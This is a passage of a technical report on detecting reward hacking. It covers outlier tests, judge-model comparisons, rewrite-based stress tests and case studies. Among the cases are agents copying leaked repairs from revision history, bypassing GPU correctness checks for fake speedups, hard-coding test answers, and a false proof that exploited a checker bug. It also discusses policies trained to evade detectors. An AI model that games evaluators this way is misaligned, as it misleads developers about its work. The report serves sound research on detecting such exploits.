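| Epidemic response, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

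Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. The samples are also tiny. The epidemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by 2.4 percentage points.

For a language model, the direct equivalent would be to compare the probabilities of each word, as the KL divergence does, but that treats a rephrased answer as different even when its content is the same. Later work has looked for representations that capture only the relevant differences.

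### A reward model with a bottleneck

A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that. An ordinary reward model's representation contains a lot that has nothing to do with quality. InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, squeezes the representation through a bottleneck of 128 or 256 numbers. It trains the reward model to maximize

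I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where X is the response, S is its compressed representation and Y is people's preference between two responses. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors representations that predict what people prefer. The second penalizes any further information about the response, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Response length is an example of what the bottleneck should remove. People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Language models trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained against an ordinary reward model.

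The October 2025 version of InfoRM adds a statistical test with four steps.

1. Collect responses from the language model before and after reinforcement learning, and compute InfoRM's compressed representation of each.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the representations from before. The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Then compute each new response's squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ), where s is its representation.
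3. Convert the distance to a p-value. If the earlier responses follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has numbers. The p-value is the share of that distribution above d².
4. Flag every response with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. The share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, indicates how severe the reward hacking is.

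The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the mean, relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose the representation had only two numbers, one for length and one for detail. Among the earlier responses, both have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because longer responses usually contain more detail. The squared distance of a response at (*x*, *y*) is then

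(x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

A long, detailed response at (2, 2) has a squared distance of 4.4. A long response with little detail, at (2, −2), has a squared distance of 40, although both points are the same straight-line distance from the mean. With two numbers, the p-value is e^(−d²/2), which gives 0.11 for the first response and about two in a billion for the second. The second p-value is so small because that length and that lack of detail very rarely occur together, though neither is very rare by itself.

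With 128 numbers per response, an ordinary response has a squared distance of around 128, and the test flags responses with a squared distance above about 168. If reinforcement learning had changed nothing, the test would flag about 1 percent of responses.

InfoRM is probably the published method most similar to the redistricting tests. It has a reference sample, a label (the distance), a p-value and a threshold. But its experiments used chatbot answers and summaries, where people's preferences define quality, rather than the work of agents.

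### When the p-values are right

The chi-squared step requires the earlier responses to be normally distributed. InfoRM's training pulls each representation toward a normal distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that the whole collection is normally distributed. Miao and colleagues, who developed InfoRM, approximately enforce normality by keeping only responses within a certain Mahalanobis distance.

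Such a filter can distort the p-values. If it removes the most unusual of the earlier responses, the rest vary less than the full set did, so every new response seems further from them. In the two-number example, removing the outermost 5 percent before computing the covariance would raise the rate of false alarms from 1 to about 2 percent. The researchers also map the representations to make exploits easier to distinguish as outliers, so the mapped representations have to be normally distributed.

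The test also needs many earlier responses, because a covariance matrix for 128 numbers has 8,256 separate entries. Estimating them from a small sample makes new responses look more distant than they are.

An analyst could avoid assuming normality by using the distance as the label in an ordinary rank test. This would require setting aside some of the earlier responses, computing their distances, and ranking the suspect response's distance among them.

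### Were the outliers exploits?

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with four open language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 sets of prompts. In their plots, the responses they had identified as exploits lie far from the earlier model's responses, while the other new responses lie among them. When they trained models against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The models' win rates against their earlier versions, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training. Euclidean and cosine distances, which ignore how the numbers vary together, did not clearly separate the exploits from other responses.

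To decide which responses were exploits, the researchers had GPT-4 read each prompt and check the response for severe repetition, overcautious refusal of harmless requests, or straying from the question. In one of their examples, a user asks about weird Christmas traditions, and the answer lists three, then gives one good wish after another.

This definition covers familiar symptoms of reward hacking but leaves out the evaluator's score. It counts a rambling answer as an exploit even if the reward model gave it a low score, and it misses a persuasive falsehood that stays on topic. The experiments therefore show that InfoRM's outliers tend to be bad in recognizable ways, which is weaker than showing that they exploit the evaluator.

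*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by largely the same team, checked the labels against human judgment. Two experts looked for the same kinds of symptoms in 200 chatbot responses and 200 summaries. GPT-4 agreed with them on 97.5 percent of the chatbot responses. It had trouble recognizing exploits in summaries, so the researchers labeled those using outliers in InfoRM's representation, and these labels agreed with the experts on 95 percent.

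The 95 percent agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the power of the chi-squared test, which came later. Agreement also depends on how common exploits are. If only ten of the 200 summaries were exploits, a detector that flagged nothing would agree with the experts 95 percent of the time.

The same paper proposes a simpler signal inside the language model itself, called energy loss. It is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the model's last layer, minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. Energy loss rose during reinforcement learning in all four models tested, and excessive increases coincided with exploits.

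*InfoRM* (2024), the original conference paper, grouped the new responses into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest earlier response. It added up these distances, weighted by cluster size, to get an index that jumped when outliers appeared. *InfoRM* suggested stopping training when the index changed by more than ten times its average previous change. An index like this can show that something has changed, but it has no null distribution, so it gives no p-values and can't show how large a value is normal.

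In both versions, the method worked only with the bottleneck. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were not reliably exploits. A developer can still train a language model against any reward model and monitor it separately with InfoRM.

Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training. The share of outliers then stayed low, but this is not independent evidence of honest work, because the training directly discouraged outliers. Pan and colleagues had warned that a policy will optimize against a detector used in training. GPT-4's preferences are better evidence that the responses improved. On one set of prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the responses of a Llama model trained with the penalty 39 percent of the time and those of one trained without it 16 percent of the time.

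### Judging several runs together

An agent's run is the full record of one attempt, including its commands and their results. A simple way to look for unusual runs is to show a judge model several at once. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests whether this helps. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 runs, of which 249 are honest and the rest contain exploits from 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs as realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent, and three software engineers reviewed them.

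The judges evaluated runs singly or in clusters of five or ten. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45 percent with single runs and 63 percent with clusters. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most with clusters of ten, by 34 percentage points. With single runs, it never flagged an honest one but missed most of the exploits.

These detection rates are macro F1 scores, not the share of exploits caught. A macro F1 score combines false alarms and misses separately for the honest and the exploiting runs, then averages the two results. A judge flipping a coin for each run would score about 50 percent, slightly more than GPT-5.2 did with single runs. GPT-5.2's low score seems to come mainly from missed exploits, since the three best judges unanimously flagged only 3.5 percent of the honest runs that the researchers analyzed.

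The clusters are based on a common training method that scores several attempts at the same task together. But Claude invented a separate scenario for each run, so the clusters appear to mix different tasks. Seeing other runs may have helped the judge mainly by giving it a general idea of what honest work looks like. Several attempts at one task would allow a closer comparison and might help more.

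### Comparing groups of runs

A judge model can miss an exploit that nobody has described to it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, some agents copied the correct repair from the project's revision history. When researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command used to do this, it labeled the command "a routine investigation step." It identified the problem only after reading a report about the exploit.

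*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes this test and presents a tool that works without a description of the exploit. The tool compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same benchmark.

1. Split every run into single actions. A language model summarizes what each action did and why, leaving out names specific to the project.
2. Convert each summary to a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and place it on a two-dimensional map where similar actions are close together.
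3. For each group, estimate how densely its actions fill each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
4. Have a person read examples from the areas where the difference is largest.

The researchers used Hodoscope to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. The project's history still contained the original code. On the map for the model MiniMax-M2.5, a cluster of actions that read the history stood out. After the benchmark's maintainers deleted the history, the model took almost four times as long and its score fell from 50 to 18.8 percent. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the benchmark seems to have 16 tasks. That would mean these four models each solved two fewer tasks, and some of that drop could be chance.

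Zhong and colleagues measured how much work the tool saves by counting the actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed exploit. They also tried the tool without the comparison between groups, so that it favored the densest areas of one group's map.

| Benchmark | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| *ImpossibleBench* | 4 | 62 | 91 |
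| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope was 6 to 23 times faster at reaching the first exploit than reading actions in random order, but this result doesn't measure how many other exploits a reviewer would miss. Comparing groups made a large difference only on *ImpossibleBench*, where the researchers compared GPT-5's runs on ordinary and impossible tasks. On the other two benchmarks, the exploit formed such a dense cluster that one group was enough. The researchers describe the density difference as a visual guide rather than a statistical test, and they give no p-value.

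A reviewer's findings can then help some judge models. Adding six examples from Hodoscope to the judges' instructions improved two older judges on *ImpossibleBench* but made the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, worse. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86 percent of the exploits without the examples and 58 percent with them, perhaps because it focused too much on those six patterns.

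Another tool doesn't use comparison groups. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated a social science method in which researchers build categories from the data instead of choosing them beforehand. Across six collections of runs, the categories covered 73 to 91 percent of the failure types that people had identified, and some that people had missed. The tool helps researchers discover what agents do, but it doesn't show which behavior is unusual for a given task.

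### Common exploits and new honest methods

The objection to rank tests applies to these methods too: a common exploit is not an outlier, and a new honest method is one.

The two-number example shows both problems. If a tenth of the earlier responses were already long and thin, clustered around (2, −2) with the same spread as the rest, they would shift the mean and widen the distribution in that direction. The p-value of a response at (2, −2) would rise from two in a billion to about 0.03, and the test would no longer flag it at a threshold of 0.01. With the original reference responses, a new response at (−2, 2), which is short but full of detail, also has a squared distance of 40. The test therefore flags it with the same p-value of two in a billion, because the Mahalanobis distance doesn't distinguish unusually good responses from unusually bad ones.

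Deshpande and colleagues found direct evidence of the first problem. As the share of honest runs in a cluster rose from 25 to 90 percent, every judge got better at identifying the type of exploit. When most runs contained exploits, the judges had fewer honest runs to compare them with.

In their paper on Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues accept both parts of the objection. An exploit that is equally common in every group weakens the signal, and one that appears in a single run may not form a visible cluster. They reply that exploits are usually concentrated in some groups, and that the analyst can choose which groups to compare. The Commit0 exploit inflated the scores of at least five models, but it still stood out because one model relied on it more heavily. If every model used an exploit equally, comparing the same model's behavior on several benchmarks could reveal it, as long as only one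 of them has the flaw. That comparison suits a leaked solution file, but it wouldn't help with a habit such as flattering judge models, which an agent could use on any task that a model grades.

Hodoscope leaves it to a person to decide whether unusual behavior is an exploit or a new honest method. A harmless cluster doesn't count as an error, because the tool is designed to find behavior worth reading. This is reasonable when a reviewer needs to read only a few actions, but it means that the tool's output alone can't show that an agent has found an exploit.

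If InfoRM's bottleneck keeps only what matters to people's preferences in the representation, a response that is new in other ways should stay close to the earlier ones. In the experiments, most new responses without the listed symptoms did stay close. But the experiments used small chatbots answering everyday questions, and reinforcement learning probably taught them few new skills. When a coding agent learns a better algorithm, its responses change in the features that people care about, and the bottleneck would preserve that change.

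## Changing an output and scoring it again

The local test on maps makes small random changes to the suspect map and checks whether they remove its bias. An analyst could similarly make small changes to an AI output, score each altered version, and check whether the score falls. For text, it is easy to construct random changes that satisfy the test's theorem, but much harder to find changes that distinguish an exploit from good work.

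### A reversible walk through texts

The theorem by Chikina and colleagues requires a reversible chain, which moves from any one text to another as often as it moves back. The derivation below is this report's own, but it uses standard methods.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the tokens so far. Fix a maximum length of *L* tokens, and fill shorter texts with blank tokens after the end. One step of the chain is then:

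1. Pick a whole number *c* from 0 to *L* − 1, each equally likely, without looking at the text.
2. Keep the first *c* tokens and delete the rest.
3. Have the reference model write the rest again.

Let π be the probability of a text under the reference model. Suppose that texts *s* and *t* both begin with the same *c* tokens, *a*, and that *s* continues with *b* and *t* with *b*′. The probability of *s* is π(a) × π(b | a), and a cut at *c* turns *s* into *t* with probability π(b′ | a). So for this cut,

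π(s) × X(s→t) = π(a) × π(b | a) × π(b′ | a)

Swapping *b* and *b*′ doesn't change the right-hand side, so the move from *t* to *s* gives the same number. If the texts differ somewhere in their first *c* tokens, a cut at *c* can't turn either into the other, and both sides of the reversibility equation are zero. The equation therefore holds for every cut. It also holds for the average over all cuts, because each cut is equally likely from either text.

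For example, suppose a model that writes two words produces "good morning" with probability 0.54 and "good evening" with probability 0.06. After "good", it picks "morning" 90 percent of the time and "evening" 10 percent of the time. The chain moves from "good morning" to "good evening" with probability ½ × 0.06 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.08, and back with probability ½ × 0.54 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.72. Both 0.54 × 0.08 and 0.06 × 0.72 equal 0.0432.

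The blank tokens keep every text the same length, so a given cut is equally likely in each. If the analyst picked the cut from the text's actual length, a given cut would have probability 1/10 in a text of ten tokens and 1/20 in one of 20, and the two sides would no longer match. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction, which is to accept a longer text only with probability old length divided by new length, and which is not needed when the length is fixed.

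Researchers already use this kind of step for other purposes. *QUEST* (2024) uses it to find better translations, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses it to get better reasoning from a model without further training.

The analyst can also restrict the walk, for instance to programs that pass the visible tests. If a rewritten program fails them, the chain stays at the current program. Moves between two passing programs keep their old probabilities, so the equation still holds for them. If the suspect program were a random draw from the reference model's passing programs, it would be an ε-outlier on a walk started from it with probability at most √(2ε).

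An agent's run also contains the results of its commands. The same argument applies if the analyst restores the environment, including files, to its state at the cut and lets the reference model continue from there. This requires a snapshot at every possible cut.

### When the walk is worth its cost

If the reference model often passes the visible tests, the walk is of little use. An analyst can instead draw 99 independent passing programs and get a p-value as low as 0.01 from an ordinary rank test. A single walk needs 20,000 texts to reach that level, because its p-value is √(2ε), which is 0.01 when ε is 1/20,000.

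The walk becomes attractive when acceptable outputs are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for database test scripts in a strict format, and only 2 of 500 samples were valid. At that rate, getting 99 valid samples would take about 25,000 attempts.

Besag and Clifford's serial test, which avoids the square root, could take much less compute. If nine in ten rewrites break the constraint, each of the two walks stays at the suspect for about nine steps before it moves, and every repeat counts as a tie. The repeats and the suspect itself make about 19 ties, so reaching a p-value of 0.01 takes about 1,900 steps if no later text matches the suspect's label. Each step rewrites half the text on average, so the test takes as much compute as about 950 full attempts.

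Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues avoid most of this waste because software can enforce a format token by token while the model writes. A test suite, however, can only check a finished program. If nearly every rewrite fails the suite, the walk hardly moves from the suspect output and the statistical test has no power.

The walk also changes the end of a text far more often than the beginning. If an exploit is in the first 20 of 1,000 tokens, only 2 percent of cuts affect it, so it survives for about 50 steps on average.

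With a pass-or-fail score as the label, the restricted test can't flag anything, because every text on the walk ties with the suspect. Without the restriction, a long walk would contain passing texts at about the reference model's pass rate. If that rate is 2 percent, the p-value from a single long walk settles at around √0.04, or 0.2. The label therefore has to be finer-grained, such as running time or a judge model's score.

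Dorman and colleagues instead used the chain to estimate the probabilities of outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. They studied a small model that writes children's stories and looked for hard-to-read ones. Their chain was more likely to accept rewrites with more extreme readability scores, and they corrected for this bias statistically. The chain and direct sampling each generated about 400 million tokens, but the chain reached outputs that were orders of magnitude rarer. An analyst could use this method to measure more bits of selection than the size of an ordinary ensemble allows. But the estimates depend on the chain mixing, a requirement the local test was designed to avoid. Dorman and colleagues warn that the estimates for the rarest outputs could still change substantially with longer runs.

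Some of the stories they found scored as difficult without being difficult in any useful sense. The readability formula adds 4.71 points for each character in the average word, and one story contained a made-up word that repeated "ru" more than 50 times. Nobody had trained the model to raise this score, but its highest-scoring stories already included what looks like an exploit.

### Honest programs break too

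Even with a good label, a more basic problem with the random walk is that correct programs are fragile too, because most changes to them introduce bugs. Fragile partisan bias in a map is suspicious because a mapmaker can draw a legal map without putting the borders at a peak of bias.

The hard-coded maze function stores three answers, and changing one makes it fail one of the three tests. Changing a single comparison in a program that actually searches for the shortest route can make it fail all three, so this measure can rate the search program as more suspicious than the hard-coded one.

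The score also depends on the reference model's abilities. If a stronger agent wrote the first half of a clever algorithm, the reference model may be unable to finish it, and the score will collapse for reasons unrelated to cheating. A low p-value from the walk is therefore evidence of careful construction, which is informative for a map but is what developers want in a program.

The best answer to this objection is to choose the edits instead of making them at random. A score that is not the result of an exploit should stay about the same after an edit that preserves the output's meaning, and should fall after an edit that removes some of its substance.

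| Source of the high score | After rewording or reformatting | After removing substance |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | Stays | Falls |
| A style the evaluator overrates | Falls | Mostly stays |
| A false claim the evaluator believes | Stays | Falls |

Such edits can detect the case in the middle row. The bottom row looks the same as the top row, so the edits will miss an exploit that doesn't depend on wording or layout.

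### A precedent from detecting AI-written text

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had already used edits to test whether a particular language model wrote a passage. Its score was the logarithm of the passage's probability under that model.

1. Blank out random two-word stretches until 15 percent of the words are gone, and have a second model fill the gaps.
2. Repeat this to get about 100 rewrites.
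3. Subtract the rewrites' average log probability from the original's, and divide by a measure of how much the rewrites vary.
4. If the result is above a threshold, conclude that the model probably wrote the passage.

Rewriting a model's own text tends to lower the probability the model assigns to it, while rewriting human text may raise or lower that probability. DetectGPT uses this difference to detect machine-written text. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, it scored a random machine-written article higher than a random human-written one 95 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the best earlier method that needed no training.

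Detection depended heavily on the choice of edits. When Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random words, the method performed poorly. They expected this, because random words lower the probability of almost any text, just as random changes break almost any program. Larger gap-filling models, which produce more sensible rewrites, improved detection.

DetectGPT's edits also don't form a reversible chain, and its signal, a drop in log probability after editing, depends on this. If the edits came from the reversible chain above, a text sampled from the model and its rewrite would have the same distribution, so their log probabilities would be equal on average. The drop appears because a different model writes the replacements. A falling score is therefore not suspicious in itself, and an analyst has to know how far the scores of ordinary outputs fall under the same edits.

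The method needed the model's probabilities and many extra calculations for each passage, and it did worse when a different model supplied the probabilities. Its successor, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), uses the probability of each token given the ones before it instead of repeatedly scoring rewrites. *Glimpse* (2024) extended that approach to proprietary models by estimating the probabilities their owners don't reveal.

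### Changing the task instead

For programs and logical rules, it is often easier to change the task than the output. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) does this with *isomorphic perturbation testing*. In its puzzles, a model must find a rule for which trains are eastbound, such as that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. A model can also satisfy a weak evaluator by just listing the eastbound trains. The test scores the same output again on a logically identical puzzle, such as one with the trains renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

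The same idea exposes the hard-coded maze function. Rotating a maze by 90 degrees doesn't change the length of its shortest route. A real search would still return 14 for the first maze after rotation, while the hard-coded function would return 0 because the rotated maze isn't in its table. A pass-or-fail score is enough to detect this difference.

This method only works if someone knows a change that preserves the right answer. The analyst also has to use a clean copy of the evaluator, since an agent that has rewritten the test script could pass every version of the task.

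*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the evaluator directly, before training. It uses fuzzing, which feeds the evaluator many automatically generated inputs, to find flaws such as accepting a program's printed output as proof that the program works.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, applied chosen edits to answers graded by a judge model. For each answer, they made five format edits, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and kept the length within 5 percent. They also made five content edits, which paraphrased the answer or extracted its key information but kept the format. They then calculated

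G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

where each drop is the original score minus the average score after that kind of edit. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The test flags an answer if G is above 0.6.

Software checked whether the edits preserved meaning. An edited answer had to score at least 0.85 for similarity to the original on a standard measure, and a second model had to assign a probability above 0.7 to each version implying the other. Summaries also had to keep most of the important names. About 94 percent of format edits and 92 percent of content edits passed, but people who checked a sample considered only about 87 percent of the edits equivalent. Format edits that failed the check raised the false-alarm rate from 6.2 to 18.3 percent.

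The content edits are the weak point of this design. They don't reliably remove substance, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning and the content edits had to pass the same checks as the format edits. A good answer may therefore lose almost nothing under either kind of edit, in which case G is a ratio of two small, noisy numbers. G can also fall outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. In the paper's example of an exploit, the format drop is 0.31 and the content drop is −0.12, so G is about 1.6.

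The paper also states a theorem that a high G guarantees a gap between the judge's score and true quality. The proof omits the necessary condition that the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted answer. Suppose an answer deserves 8 points and gets 8, but the judge gives the same content only 5 points in plain paragraphs. If a content edit lowers the score by 1 point, G is 0.75, even though the original score was correct.

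### What the stress test caught and missed

Akter and colleagues tested four tasks: summarizing posts, following instructions, handling safety-related requests, and answering questions at length with citations. They trained Llama models of two sizes against two judges, GPT-4 and a Llama model. Three people labeled 1,200 pairs of responses, about 17 percent of which involved exploits.

The paper's headline result is a precision (the share of flagged cases that were exploits) of 74.2 percent and a power of 78.6 percent. These match its figures for summaries graded by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in its main results table. The overall figures, in an appendix, are 71.7 and 75.2 percent.

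All of these numbers come from a group of detectors that included the edits, a check of the model's reasoning, and a detector that tracks how well the judge's scores agree with people's. When the edits were removed, F1, which combines precision and power, fell only from 0.734 to 0.694.

The researchers also built 150 examples of each of three exploits that don't depend on format. The table shows the share of exploits detected.

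| Exploit | Edits alone | Agreement with people | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident falsehoods | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Flattering agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Made-up citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The edits missed more than 80 percent of the last three kinds, which is expected because a made-up citation is as persuasive in a bullet point as in a paragraph. The detector that compares the judge with people did much better on those, but it needs human ratings.

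The test was also less accurate when the researchers trained models to keep exploiting the judge while evading the edits. Precision fell to 65.9 percent and power to 68.7 percent, and false alarms rose from 5.1 to 12.3 percent. The method performed only slightly worse with kinds of edits it had not been tuned on, such as reordering sentences or changing the tone, and F1 fell from 0.734 to 0.709.

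The paper also reports 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent power for agents in games and other simulations, but these figures aren't evidence about edits. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for six detectors that don't perturb anything, and the 2026 appendix describes the same six. Some of these detectors compare the agent's reward with its true performance, which an analyst usually can't observe.

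### Comparing the drop with an ensemble

The stress test has no null distribution. Akter and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 because it worked best on human-labeled examples, so a G of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any particular false-alarm rate.

An ensemble could supply a baseline. The analyst would apply the same format edits to many reference outputs for the same task, measure how far each score falls, and use that drop as the label in a global test. With 999 reference outputs and five edits each, this would take about 6,000 scores. The edits wouldn't have to be reversible, because the suspect output and the reference outputs would go through the same procedure.

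This would also correct for the judge that underrates plain paragraphs. If every well-formatted answer loses about 3 points when rewritten as plain paragraphs, a suspect output that loses 3 is ordinary, while one that loses 6 depends unusually heavily on its format. The test would still miss an exploit that the reference model shares.

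## Telling an exploit from exceptional work

An unusual score, representation or response to edits does not show that the evaluator overrated an output. The best legitimate work is also unusual, so a developer who rejects every outlier will reject that work along with the exploits.

### Two honest outliers

AlphaGo's Move 37, from the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, is the standard example of exceptional work that looks anomalous. AlphaGo had learned how people play from thousands of expert games, and Google put the chance that a human would choose this move at 1 in 10,000. Lee's Move 78, two games later, had the same estimated chance. A test for unlikely moves would have flagged both moves, but according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, each helped its player win.

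The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the probability of one particular move, so it is not a p-value. A p-value would be the sum of the probabilities of every move at least as unlikely. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so the total could have been as high as about 3 percent. Go has many unlikely moves, so playing one of them is less surprising than a 1 in 10,000 event.

The best evidence that Move 37 was not an exploit is that AlphaGo won the game, under rules it couldn't change. AlphaGo chose its moves with the help of a value network, which predicts the winner from a position, so a strange move might have scored well only because the network misjudged it. The win is evidence that doesn't rely on the network's predictions, but it is weak evidence about a single move, since AlphaGo won four of the five games.

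The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more extreme outlier. Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No realistic sample of attempts by an earlier model would contain another proof, so the p-value would be the lowest the sample size allows.

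A false proof had received the same score four months earlier, in July. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's proof checker. If the label is Lean's verdict, the two proofs can't be told apart, because Lean accepted both and nobody else had solved either problem.

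### Speedups of a hundred times

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve programs for Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs). The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Import AI (2025) noted that a Twitter user had examined some of the programs and that some of the results were bogus.

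Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and it had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized, said it had fixed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise its paper. The revised version, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of programs that passed the benchmark's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

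A global test would probably have flagged these programs, but it would also have flagged a real hundredfold speedup, which is what Sakana thought it had. The company needed other evidence to tell an exploit from a real speedup.

### A measure the optimizer has not seen

A second measure of quality is most useful if the optimizer had no chance to optimize against it. For a GPU program, this could be a correctness check on new inputs, run by separate software. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly optimize GPU programs and other algorithms, and evaluates their code on realistic tasks withheld from the agents.

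For a Lean proof, the natural second measure is an independently written proof checker. This can fail, as it did in the Collatz case, where the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug, in which case nanoda was no longer a measure unseen by the optimizer.

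The Riemann proof passed a much harder version of this check. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that their checking method can't accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that translates con-leche into machine code could still cause an error. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that there is a second version in another language because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both.

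Two measures can also share a flaw that the optimizer didn't cause. If one judge model accepts a made-up citation, another often will too, so their agreement proves little. Running the code or looking up the citation is a better second measure because it would fail for different reasons.

### A limit on honest scores

Sometimes an analyst can calculate the highest score that honest work could get. Any output that scores above that limit is an exploit or a measurement error, so no ensemble is needed. *ImpossibleBench* sets the limit at zero by altering its tests so that no honest program can pass them.

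Hardware limits how fast a GPU program can run. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) estimate the shortest possible running time from the amount of calculation and data a task requires and the hardware's specifications. They call this the speed-of-light bound. If a program has to move 6 gigabytes of data and the chip can move 3 terabytes per second, the program needs at least 2 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 5 milliseconds, no program that does the full task can be more than 2.5 times as fast, so a reported speedup of 50 times must be false.

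Hari and colleagues tested agents on 59 problems from KernelBench, which Sakana had also used. They found that without checks for exploits, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. With the checks, their best setup for GPT-5 was on average about twice as fast as PyTorch. This is far below Sakana's 10 to 100 times, though Sakana used different models and a larger set of problems.

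The limit can't catch an exploit that stays below it. In the example above, a program that skips half the work and reports a speedup of 2 would pass. Hari and colleagues therefore also give a judge model a description of the work each program should do and have it look for missing steps. The limit also depends on a correct description of the task. If the task allows less precise numbers, for instance, a program has less data to move, so a legitimate speedup can be higher than the analyst's limit.

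Most tasks have no known score limit that only an exploit could exceed. Nobody can calculate how good an honest essay could be, and a correct proof of a famous conjecture gets the same score as a false proof that the checker accepts.

### Reading the output

Inspection revealed the Sakana exploit and also helped certify the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions.

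1. Does the formal statement match the conjecture? It came from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared them and found that it does.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers accepted it. They worked from an exported copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

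In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Only the first question requires human judgment, and no proof checker can answer it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code for a theorem. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume so.

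Longer outputs are harder to inspect. Another AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. Reading every output of a coding agent is also impractical, so developers need a way to choose which to read.

### Comparing the gap with an ensemble

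An analyst can use a second measure to tell an exploit from exceptional work. The label is the gap between the evaluator's score and the second measure, and the null distribution is the distribution of that gap across the reference outputs.

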